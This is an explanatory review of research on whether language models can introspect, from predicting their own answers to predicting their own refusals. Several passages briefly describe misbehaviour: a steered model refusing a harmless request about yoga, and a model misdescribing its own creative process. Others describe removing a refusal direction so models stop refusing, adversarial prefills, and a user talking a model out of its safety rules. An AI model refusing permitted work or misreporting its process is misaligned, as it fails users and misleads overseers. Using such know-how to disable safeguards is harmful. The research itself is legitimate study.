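# Can language models report on themselves when the subject is harm? Introspective self-reports on ordinary tasks and in safety-relevant contexts

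## What makes a self-report introspective, and why harmful content might change it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users can ask it about itself, for example how sure it is of an answer, why it turned down a request, or whether it meant what it just wrote. Its replies are self-reports, meaning statements about its own states, past output, reasons or likely behaviour. Many researchers call a self-report introspective only if it is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes, rather than because the model drew on general knowledge or on text that anyone can read.

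Interest in model introspection is largely practical. Finding out what goes on inside a model takes painstaking analysis, and *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) argued that people could skip much of that work with an introspective model by simply asking about its beliefs and goals. Most experiments so far have used harmless material such as number sequences, animal names and everyday nouns, but an overseer would most like to ask about refusals, harmful requests and the model's own misconduct.

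### How a model produces text

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's list information drawn from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and the output of a small neural network that handles one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

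A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), so the most likely token is nearly always drawn at a low temperature, and unlikely tokens are drawn more often at a high one. Whoever runs the model chooses T, and its value does not appear in the model's input.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A user sees only the tokens, but the model can still use activations from earlier positions, through attention, when it writes later tokens. In principle, then, what a model computed earlier could inform what it reports now. Experiments have to determine whether the model uses this information when someone asks it about itself.

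Developers train language models in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to continue text of every kind. The result is a base model, which will continue a recipe or an argument as readily as it answers a question. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on conversations and on judgements of good and bad replies, until it follows instructions, declines harmful ones and describes itself in a certain way. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, separates the user's turns from the assistant's. A prefill is text that someone other than the model writes at the start of the assistant's turn.

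Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) finds a direction for text in capital letters by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt written in capitals. The difference is a steering vector, v. Adding αv to the activations x while the model runs pushes the computation towards the concept, and α sets the strength. Lindsey's main method, concept injection, is to add such a vector and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what.

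Refusal can correspond to a direction too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

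Later work has complicated this picture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for eleven sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably (typical cosine similarity 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical), yet pushing along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying. "That request was harmful" and "I was about to refuse it" are then reports about different states, and a model could get one right and the other wrong.

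### Two working definitions

Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts that cannot be derived from training data. A model M1 has introspective access to a fact F if M1 reports F correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" is not introspective, since many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" may be true, but that fact was very likely in the model's training data or instructions. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may or may not be introspective. If the model received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, another model given that feedback would reach the same conclusion. Without such feedback, the report might be introspective.

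Nobody can give M2 all of M1's training data, so Binder and colleagues trained M2 on examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that these would work about as well. On simple tasks, M1 still predicted its own behaviour better than M2 did. The definition does not specify how M1 does this, but Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which the model internally runs the computation it would run in the hypothetical case and derives its answer from the result.

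Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds this definition too weak because it includes conclusions that a model draws from reading its own output, and because it concerns facts about the model's behaviour rather than access to its internal states. He would call the ability that Binder describes "self-modelling". His own definition of introspection has four criteria.

The first criterion is accuracy, which means the description must be true. A model fails it by claiming knowledge it does not have or by misdescribing how it performs a calculation. The second is grounding, which means the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but the report is not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and would produce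 it without inspecting its own architecture. The third is internality, which means the state must not influence the report through text the model has already written. Suppose a user has talked a model out of its safety rules, and the model notices this from its own odd replies. Its conclusion is correct and useful, but it fails this criterion because the model drew it from text, as any reader of the conversation could.

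Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that the model has registered its state before the report puts it into words. For example, researchers might ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". If it replies that it is thinking about love, the reply is accurate and has an internal cause. But the model may have begun the sentence as usual and said "love" only because the push affected the last word. Lindsey concedes that he cannot directly demonstrate that a model registered its state first. He tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Claude models sometimes pass this test, but not reliably.

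Researchers now use these criteria as a checklist. For example, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies them one by one to a new test, and satisfies the internality criterion by changing the model's activations but not the visible input.

### The dispute over privileged access

In the philosophy of mind, people have privileged access to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether introspection in a language model requires this kind of access.

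Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition in which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They follow philosophers who hold that people also infer what is in their own minds much as they infer what is in other people's.

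Comșa and Shanahan use two conversations with Google's Gemini models to show what they count as introspection. In one, they asked for a short poem about elephants and an account of the creative process. The account mentioned reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do, and they attribute the whole report to imitation of human self-reports in the training data. The other conversation was about sampling temperature. Gemini at first mostly denied having one. They then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shapes the sentence and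 the model reasons from the sentence to its report. They add that the answers are not always right and that they offer the case to clarify the concept.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, replied with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. If the person then reports a fever, the report is accurate and causally linked to the fever, but it is not introspective in any ordinary sense. Song and colleagues therefore require the process behind a model's introspective report to be more reliable than any process an uninformed outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their motive is again practical, because a model that reads its own output and draws conclusions does nothing that an external evaluator could not do.

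They also reran the elephant test on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at temperatures from 0 to 2. This time they asked for a sentence that was factual, crazy or neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after being told to write a crazy sentence and a low one after being told to write a factual sentence. In a follow-up, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no model judged its own sentences more accurately than other models did.

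These experiments weaken the example more than the definition, because a report at chance level fails Comșa and Shanahan's own condition of accuracy. The thermometer is a harder case for them because its report is accurate.

Lindsey sides with Song and colleagues. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient. They point out that everything a model does depends on its activations, including labelling a review as positive or negative, which nobody counts as introspection. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size would be reliable and would use private information, but it would not represent the state as a state. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of second-order computation, meaning representations about other representations. This requirement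 is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion, and accuracy scores alone cannot show that a model meets it.

For reports about harm, privileged access is the condition that matters in practice. If a second model could judge equally well from the same transcript whether the first had misbehaved, an overseer would learn nothing extra by asking the first.

### Cheaper explanations of a correct report

Every test of introspection has to rule out three other explanations for an accurate self-report, one of which is general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Almost any recent model can predict that a chat assistant will decline to help build a weapon, and the prediction will usually be true of the model itself. Binder's comparison with a second model addresses this, since both models have that general knowledge. But a model can still predict itself better than the second model does without introspecting.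 *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recounts an earlier study of judgements about language, in which Song and colleagues found that models' advantage in describing themselves came largely from similarity. A model predicts similar models fairly well, and it is most similar to itself.

Another possible explanation for an accurate self-report is inference from visible text, as in the temperature case. This can happen even in experiments that seem to rule it out. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short first-person accounts of actions, some of them unethical, each with a label computed from the model's own activations. After enough examples, the model could predict the label of a new account, apparently by consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with simple classifiers that received only the initial encodings of the input words. For labels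 based on the main axis of variation in the activations, the classifiers matched or outperformed the model. For labels tied to ethical content, Singh and colleagues replaced the direction used to compute the labels with an arbitrary one in the same activations, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The model had probably been sorting the accounts by meaning rather than consulting its activations.

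The remaining alternative to introspection is a script learned in post-training. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, gave prompts that invite self-description to eight small open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12 per cent of the base models' replies. In the post-trained versions, they appeared in 36 per cent of replies to plain text and 53 per cent when the same prompts were in the chat template. Statements such as "I feel" fell from 15 per cent without the template to 1 per cent with it. The post-trained models had the same weights with and without the template, so formatting alone changed what they wrote about their inner lives.

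Maczan's models had at most nine billion parameters, and another language model scored the replies, although a hand check of 87 of them agreed closely. A scripted report can still be true. A model without feelings is correct when it disclaims them, just as a transformer is correct when it says it is one. To tell whether a report is scripted, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the report changes with it.

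### Why results on ordinary tasks may not carry over

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) noted in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* that existing studies of introspection used benign tasks, and that it was unclear whether the ability extends to safety contexts. There are several reasons it might not.

Post-training shapes both a model's refusals and how it talks about itself, and the two can interfere. Lindsey reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals performed better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) proposes that learning to refuse may also teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states. The same study finds that base models cannot tell an injected concept from no injection, so post-training seems to produce this ability and then partly hide it. Testing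 introspection on harmful material involves both refusal and self-report, so this interference can affect the results.

Harmful content can also trigger a refusal that looks like self-knowledge. Suppose a prefill has led a model to write something dangerous, and a researcher asks whether it meant to. "No, I don't help with that" is the right answer, but a model with ordinary safety training may disown dangerous text in the conversation no matter who wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that rejected such text mostly cited safety or refusal as the reason. This problem hardly arises on ordinary tasks. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply and asked the same question, the model had no safety reason to disown the word. The natural comparison is with harmful text that a model wrote without a prefill, but there is little of it because chat models refuse nearly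 all plainly harmful requests.

An accurate report about harm may require a model to admit that it would comply with a dangerous request, or that it wrote the offending passage itself. Post-training favours replies that suit a harmless assistant, so such admissions might be rare even when the model has full access to the relevant state. Admitting a wrong guess about a number sequence does not conflict with the model's training in this way. A wrong report about harm is therefore weaker evidence of missing access than a wrong report about arithmetic.

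Self-reports could also be more accurate when the subject is harm. Developers train refusal more heavily than most behaviours, and if a single direction in a model's activations accounts for much of it, a coming refusal may be easier to report than most states. Refusals are also easier to guess from general knowledge than number sequences are, so it is more important to compare a model's high accuracy on them with an outside model's.

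## Predicting one's own behaviour on ordinary tasks

Research on self-prediction grew out of research on confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. Calibration is the simplest case of a model predicting something about itself, and researchers had trouble distinguishing self-knowledge from general knowledge even in the first attempts to measure it.

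### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. They first measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. They sorted a model's predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened calibration, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

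Kadavath and colleagues then had models judge their own answers. A model answered a question, was shown its answer again as a "proposed answer" and had to say whether it was true or false. Given a few worked examples, the models were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers overall. But Kadavath and colleagues point out that whether an answer is true is a question about the world, and it does not depend on which model proposed the answer. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This may be because small models make more obvious mistakes, but the result gives no sign that models have an advantage in judging their own answers.

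A third experiment came closer to self-knowledge. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from a model and counted how many were right. They then trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would know the answer. They added an extra numerical output for the prediction, because having the model state a percentage in words had brought no major gains in early trials. They scored the predictions by the chance that a question the model could answer received a higher value than one it could not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, and its confidence on new tasks was often far too low. The predictions also responded sensibly to context. The model gave an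 18 per cent chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78 per cent chance when the prompt included an article about the one in Idaho.

Such a predictor might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average confidence was 0.46, compared with 0.41 on those that only B answered correctly. B's average confidence was 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. So the predictions contained some information specific to each model, but the differences were only five and seven percentage points. When they trained both models to predict whether A would answer correctly, A had no advantage. When they trained both to predict whether B would, B did slightly better (0.87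 against 0.85).

Results on later models are more mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that post-training made their own models look badly calibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. Binder and colleagues included the question "would your answer be correct?" in their early trials with newer models, and most of the models did no better than a rule that always guesses the more common outcome. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of models contradicting themselves. One model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but denied knowing the answer when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. These single cases show that a model's claims about what it knows can overstate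 or understate what it can answer, but they do not show how common this is.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own answers, whether or not the answers were right, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. For example, they gave a model the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the second letter of the reply it would give if asked for the next country. In a separate conversation, they simply asked it for the next country. If it replied "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked for a feature rather than the whole answer because a model could produce the whole answer just by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

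The researchers first collected a model's actual answers, then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 questions about those answers to produce M1. The training prompts came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and choices between more and less profitable courses of action. The test prompts came from six others, including lists of animals, exam questions and choices between short-term and long-term gain. The features of its answers that M1 had to predict were much the same in training and testing, so it had practised predicting an answer's second letter, but never for lists of animals.

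Next they fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same questions and answers about M1. Both models then predicted M1's behaviour on the test prompts.

An example with invented numbers shows why M2 is included. Suppose M1 continues 100 number sequences and gives an even number 80 times. If M1 always predicts "even", it scores 80 per cent without using any information about the individual sequence. Suppose also that 12 of the sequences contain only odd numbers, and that M1 continues each of those with an odd number. After some training, M1 can learn the rule "odd after odd numbers, otherwise even" and score 92 per cent. M2 can learn the same rule from the same examples and get the same score, so M1's score alone would not show self-knowledge. Only the other eight odd answers, which follow no visible pattern, could provide evidence of privileged access. If M1 predicted six of them and M2 none,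 M1 would score 98 per cent against M2's 92, and this six-point lead would need explaining.

M1 could still lead because it is the more capable model, so Binder and colleagues ran each comparison in both directions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test prompts.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Outside model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
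| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4 | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. More examples did not close this gap. In a separate run, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 16.3 to 37.3 per cent with training, but this was only 0.8 points higher than the outside models' accuracy at predicting it.

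Two further tests support the view that M1 uses something beyond its examples. One tested whether a model can predict how likely its different answers are. A model that names "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent should predict "a" as its second letter 70 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues had trained M1 only on its most likely answers, so the examples did not show how likely the alternatives were. When Llama predicted second letters in the animal task, its predicted probabilities missed the real ones by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for an outside model with the same training. The advantage was clear for letters and first words, but for Llama it was not clear on choices with an ethical side, such as whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option.

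In the other test, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that could predict itself by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using examples that didn't ask for predictions. This also shifted its answers on prompts outside the new training set. On prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old answers 21.7 per cent. If the model had memorised a self-description during the first round of training, its predictions would have matched the old answers better. GPT-4 behaved similarly and GPT-3.5 less clearly so. However, models lost the ability to predict themselves when the second round of training used many more examples.

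### Where the advantage disappears

All these successes involve very short answers. The models did no better than guessing the most common outcome when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, the tone of a film review or the length of a reply. Self-simulation would explain this difference. A model can probably simulate one word internally, but a story requires hundreds of successive words, each depending on the ones before.

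Training on these questions also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On a test of how well models understand their own situation, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.48 after self-prediction training. A control version, trained on similar tasks that required no self-prediction, scored 0.49. After self-prediction training, GPT-4o improved markedly only at predicting its own next tokens, from 0.26 to 0.41, which is almost the skill it had practised.

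The most telling failure involved chat models' tendency to abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict whether it would give way and was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted the same thing with 76.5 per cent accuracy. Llama's reports were useful, but privileged access added nothing to them, even though this question is among the closest in the study to what an overseer would want to ask.

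### Judgements about language

M2 may also have predicted M1's behaviour less well than M1 did because the two models differ. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and learned from different data. A fairer test would compare M1 with a model nearly identical to it.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including several versions of the same model that differed only in the random seed used for training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with only one of them grammatical, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep".

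They measured each model's preference twice. The direct measure came from the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A positive value means the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. For the second measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and computed the same kind of difference from the probabilities of the two possible replies. They then correlated ΔMeta for each model A with ΔDirect for every model B, including A. If A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with that of a very similar model.

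Song and colleagues found that language models' grammar judgements did not reflect special access to their own probabilities. The models judged grammar well both when asked directly and when measured by their probabilities, so they had understood the questions. Yet the correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and was no stronger than the correlation with the probabilities of its near twins or of other models in its family. Only for unrelated models was the correlation lower, by 0.03. After accounting for how similar any two models' probabilities were, the study found that models' judgements matched their own probabilities slightly less well than the trend predicted.

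Grammar might be an unusually hard subject for introspection, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text. The texts were encyclopedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no right answer, so a model's judgement cannot match its probabilities merely because both are correct. They again found no self-advantage, including in a separate analysis of the largest models.

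This is a much stricter control than Binder and colleagues used, but the two studies differ in other ways too. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. Their questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, were also about English rather than the model itself, so a model could have access to its own probabilities and still not use them to answer. The result is therefore better evidence about whether models use such access unprompted than about whether they can be trained to use it.

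### Introspect-Bench

A newer benchmark puts questions about the model itself to models without any special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, use π for a model's policy, the function that gives the probability of each next token for any text. They count a model as introspective about some feature of its policy if it can compute that feature accurately without first writing the text out. Their Introspect-Bench contains 796 items in four tasks:

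- The model predicts the word at a given position near the start of its answer.
- It reads an ethical dilemma and predicts the probabilities it would give to two courses of action after reasoning at length.
- It sees a text it wrote and picks out the prompt that produced it from a set of paraphrases.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Naphade and colleagues tried to separate self-modelling from outside inference by choosing open-ended tasks with no standard answer that a model could have memorised. They compared the responses of 11 models to check that models answer differently. The comparison is weaker evidence of this than they claim, because at least some models answered quite alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the two closest responses to an item had an average similarity of between 0.77 and 0.94, depending on the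 task.

The models also predicted one another's behaviour. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Llama 3.3 70B led on the word task with 60 per cent and on the dilemmas with 70 per cent, while Grok 4.1 Fast led at recognising prompts with 61 per cent. Every model scored above 90 per cent in the clue game, so those scores are of little use for comparing them.

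This comparison lacks both earlier controls. Binder and colleagues gave the outsider thousands of examples of M1's behaviour, whereas the outsiders here had none. Song and colleagues compared each model with near twins, whereas Naphade and colleagues averaged over models from several companies. One would expect an advantage in such a comparison if each model simply assumed that others answer as it does, because it would be right about itself and often wrong about the rest.

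On the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave after reasoning at length, those it gave immediately, and those it gave when asked to predict where its reasoning would lead. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking a model to imagine the outcome of careful thought may simply make it answer more carefully, and the comparison included no second model to help distinguish these explanations.

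The mechanism that Naphade and colleagues propose fits the second reading at least as well. They examined Qwen3-32B with a method that converts the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. The immediate and predicted answers diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network. At that layer, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text when it was predicting its own reasoning, an effect they call attention diffusion and found across the dilemmas they tested. When they transplanted the more even pattern into a run that gave an immediate answer, it accounted for 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. The pattern therefore has a causal effect, but about three quarters of the difference has some other source. They conjecture that diffusion stops the model from fixing on particular words and leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. This would mean that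 the model reads the prompt better, which doesn't require it to represent its own states.

In a smaller experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model then became better at saying what its first or second word would be, although no training example included this question. This might be how models that were never trained to predict themselves gain some ability to do so. The model might equally have learned to associate a prompt with a word and repeat that word whenever the prompt appears.

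### What survives the disagreement

There is little evidence that models without special training have an advantage. Song and colleagues found no advantage. In Binder and colleagues' study, only GPT-4o did better before training than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. The advantage in Introspect-Bench comes from the least strict of the three comparisons.

The advantage after training is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, by 13 and 17 percentage points. These gaps cannot come from general knowledge or from the examples, because M2 had both. They could still arise because a model is more similar to itself than to another model. Testing this explanation would require an M2 that has learned from M1's answers and differs from M1 only in its random starting point, which Binder and colleagues did not have.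 Their behaviour-change test does not rule out similarity either, since a model whose answers have shifted is still most similar to itself. The test does show that the predictions change with the model's current behaviour, which would not happen if the model followed a fixed script.

Looking inside the model avoids the need to find a perfect outsider to compare it with. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences that the training text never stated. Partway through training, the model chose well, but its descriptions of the preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. With more training the correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. The study then compared 32 pairs of models that had learned the same preferences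 and chose equally well, but only one model in each pair described the preferences accurately. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for describing (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08). This is evidence that an accurate report can depend on the same internal information as the behaviour, which is the grounding that Lindsey's definition requires. However, the setting was narrow, and the preferences belonged to invented characters.

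Language models can therefore predict their own behaviour on ordinary tasks, but only for short answers and mostly after being trained to do so. Binder and colleagues concede that this ability has no practical use yet, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a harmless question can just ask it. There is more reason to ask for a prediction before making a dangerous request, but their results do not extend to that case because they trained the models only on prompts that the models had not refused.

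## Predicting one's own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict their own refusals without training them to do so. Each model first saw a request, stated whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then responded to the request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction. An automated classifier labeled each response as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted both full and partial refusals as refusals.

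The 300 requests cover ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic has five clearly safe requests (harm level 1), five edgy but harmless (level 2), ten borderline (level 3), five likely harmful (level 4) and five clearly harmful (level 5). With two paraphrases of each request, every model made 900 predictions, except Llama, which made 1,070 because it received some extra variants.

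| Model | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

A lower calibration error is better. Sensitivity and criterion come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect a faint signal in noise.

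### Sensitivity and bias

Here the signal is a refusal. If a model predicts a refusal and then refuses, this is a hit. If it predicts a refusal and then complies, this is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of requests it answered for which it had predicted a refusal. The theory assumes that every request gives the predictor some amount of evidence for a coming refusal, that this amount follows one bell curve for requests the model will refuse and another for requests it will answer, and that the predictor says "refuse" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Then:

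d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and it is 0 if the predictor cannot tell refusals from compliance at all. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold. It is 0 halfway between the curves, negative when the predictor leans towards predicting refusal, and positive when it leans towards compliance.

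GPT-5.2 has a d′ of 2.40 and a c of 0.18. These values give z(H) = 1.20 − 0.18 = 1.02 and z(F) = −1.20 − 0.18 = −1.38, or a hit rate of about 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.08. These rates fit the raw counts. Gondil reports 55 refusals that GPT-5.2 failed to predict and 45 false alarms, which implies that it refused about 360 times in 900 and predicted about 305 of those refusals.

Llama's predictions were less accurate than its sensitivity would allow because they were biased towards refusal. Its d′ of 3.29 is far higher than GPT-5.2's, and with a neutral threshold would make about 95 per cent of its predictions correct. Llama could apparently rank requests by how likely it was to refuse them, but its threshold was so low that it predicted refusal for many requests it went on to answer. The published criterion implies a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent. The true rate is probably higher,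 because Llama's predictions were only 68.7 per cent accurate on requests that it always or nearly always answered, which means about 31 per cent false alarms. With that rate and the same hit rate, its d′ would be about 3.0, still well above GPT-5.2's.

Gondil interprets the two Claude models' results as a sign of improvement between generations. Sonnet 4.5 is more accurate and better calibrated than Sonnet 4, but its sensitivity is slightly lower. Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and missed only 3 refusals, so its main weakness was also that its threshold for predicting a refusal was too low. Sonnet 4.5 may have a better threshold rather than better access to its own behaviour.

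All these figures depend on what counts as a refusal, because many replies decline one part of a request and help with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude models and GPT-5.2, and hardly at all for Llama. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 56.8 per cent, below Llama's 79.7. A fall that large means at least 289 of GPT-5.2's roughly 360 refusals were partial. The models had to predict whether they would refuse with a yes or no, and neither answer described GPT-5.2's usual behaviour well.

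Accuracy also varied by topic. The Claude models predicted their replies on hate speech with 98.9 to 100 per cent accuracy, while GPT-5.2 did worst on that topic, at 82.2 per cent. Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic for every model, at 85.6 to 91.9 per cent. This can't be right for GPT-5.2, which scored lower on hate speech, or for Llama, whose average over all topics was 80.0 per cent, below the whole range given for weapons. Gondil suggests that the Claude models did better on hate speech than on weapons because safety training covers hate speech explicitly, whereas questions about weapons often have legitimate uses in history or chemistry. That is plausible, but each topic has only 30 requests, and nobody outside the companies knows how much training each topic received.

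### Near the boundary

To test predictions in unclear cases, Gondil grouped requests by how often a model refused them across the different wordings. Models predicted their behaviour much less accurately for requests they sometimes refused. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.4 per cent on requests it consistently answered to 66.0 per cent on those it usually answered, and Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 77.8 per cent. Sensitivity also fell, from 1.78 to 0.51 for GPT-5.2. Gondil concludes that models lose their ability to discriminate near the boundary between answering and refusing, and adds that variable behaviour is inherently hard to predict.

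Much of this fall follows from the design. Each request had three wordings, with one reply to each, so a model "usually answered" a request if it refused one wording and "usually refused" it if it refused two. If a model makes the same prediction for all three wordings of such a request, at most two predictions can be right, which caps its accuracy at 67 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0 per cent on requests it usually answered and 69.1 per cent on those it usually refused, about as well as a predictor that ignores wording could do. The Claude models scored between 75 and 79 per cent, so they seem to have anticipated some of the effect of the wording, although they had only 32 to 38 such requests each.

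The sensitivity figures are even harder to interpret. For requests that a model never refused, the hit rate is undefined because there are no refusals to predict. Gondil applies a standard correction that adds half a hit and one extra trial, which sets the hit rate to exactly 0.5, so GPT-5.2's d′ of 1.78 for these requests reflects only its low false-alarm rate. Near the boundary, d′ depends on whether a model can tell which of three wordings it will refuse, and a model that makes the same prediction for all three scores zero however well it knows its general tendency to refuse. The difference between the two d′ values is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's self-knowledge deteriorates near the boundary.

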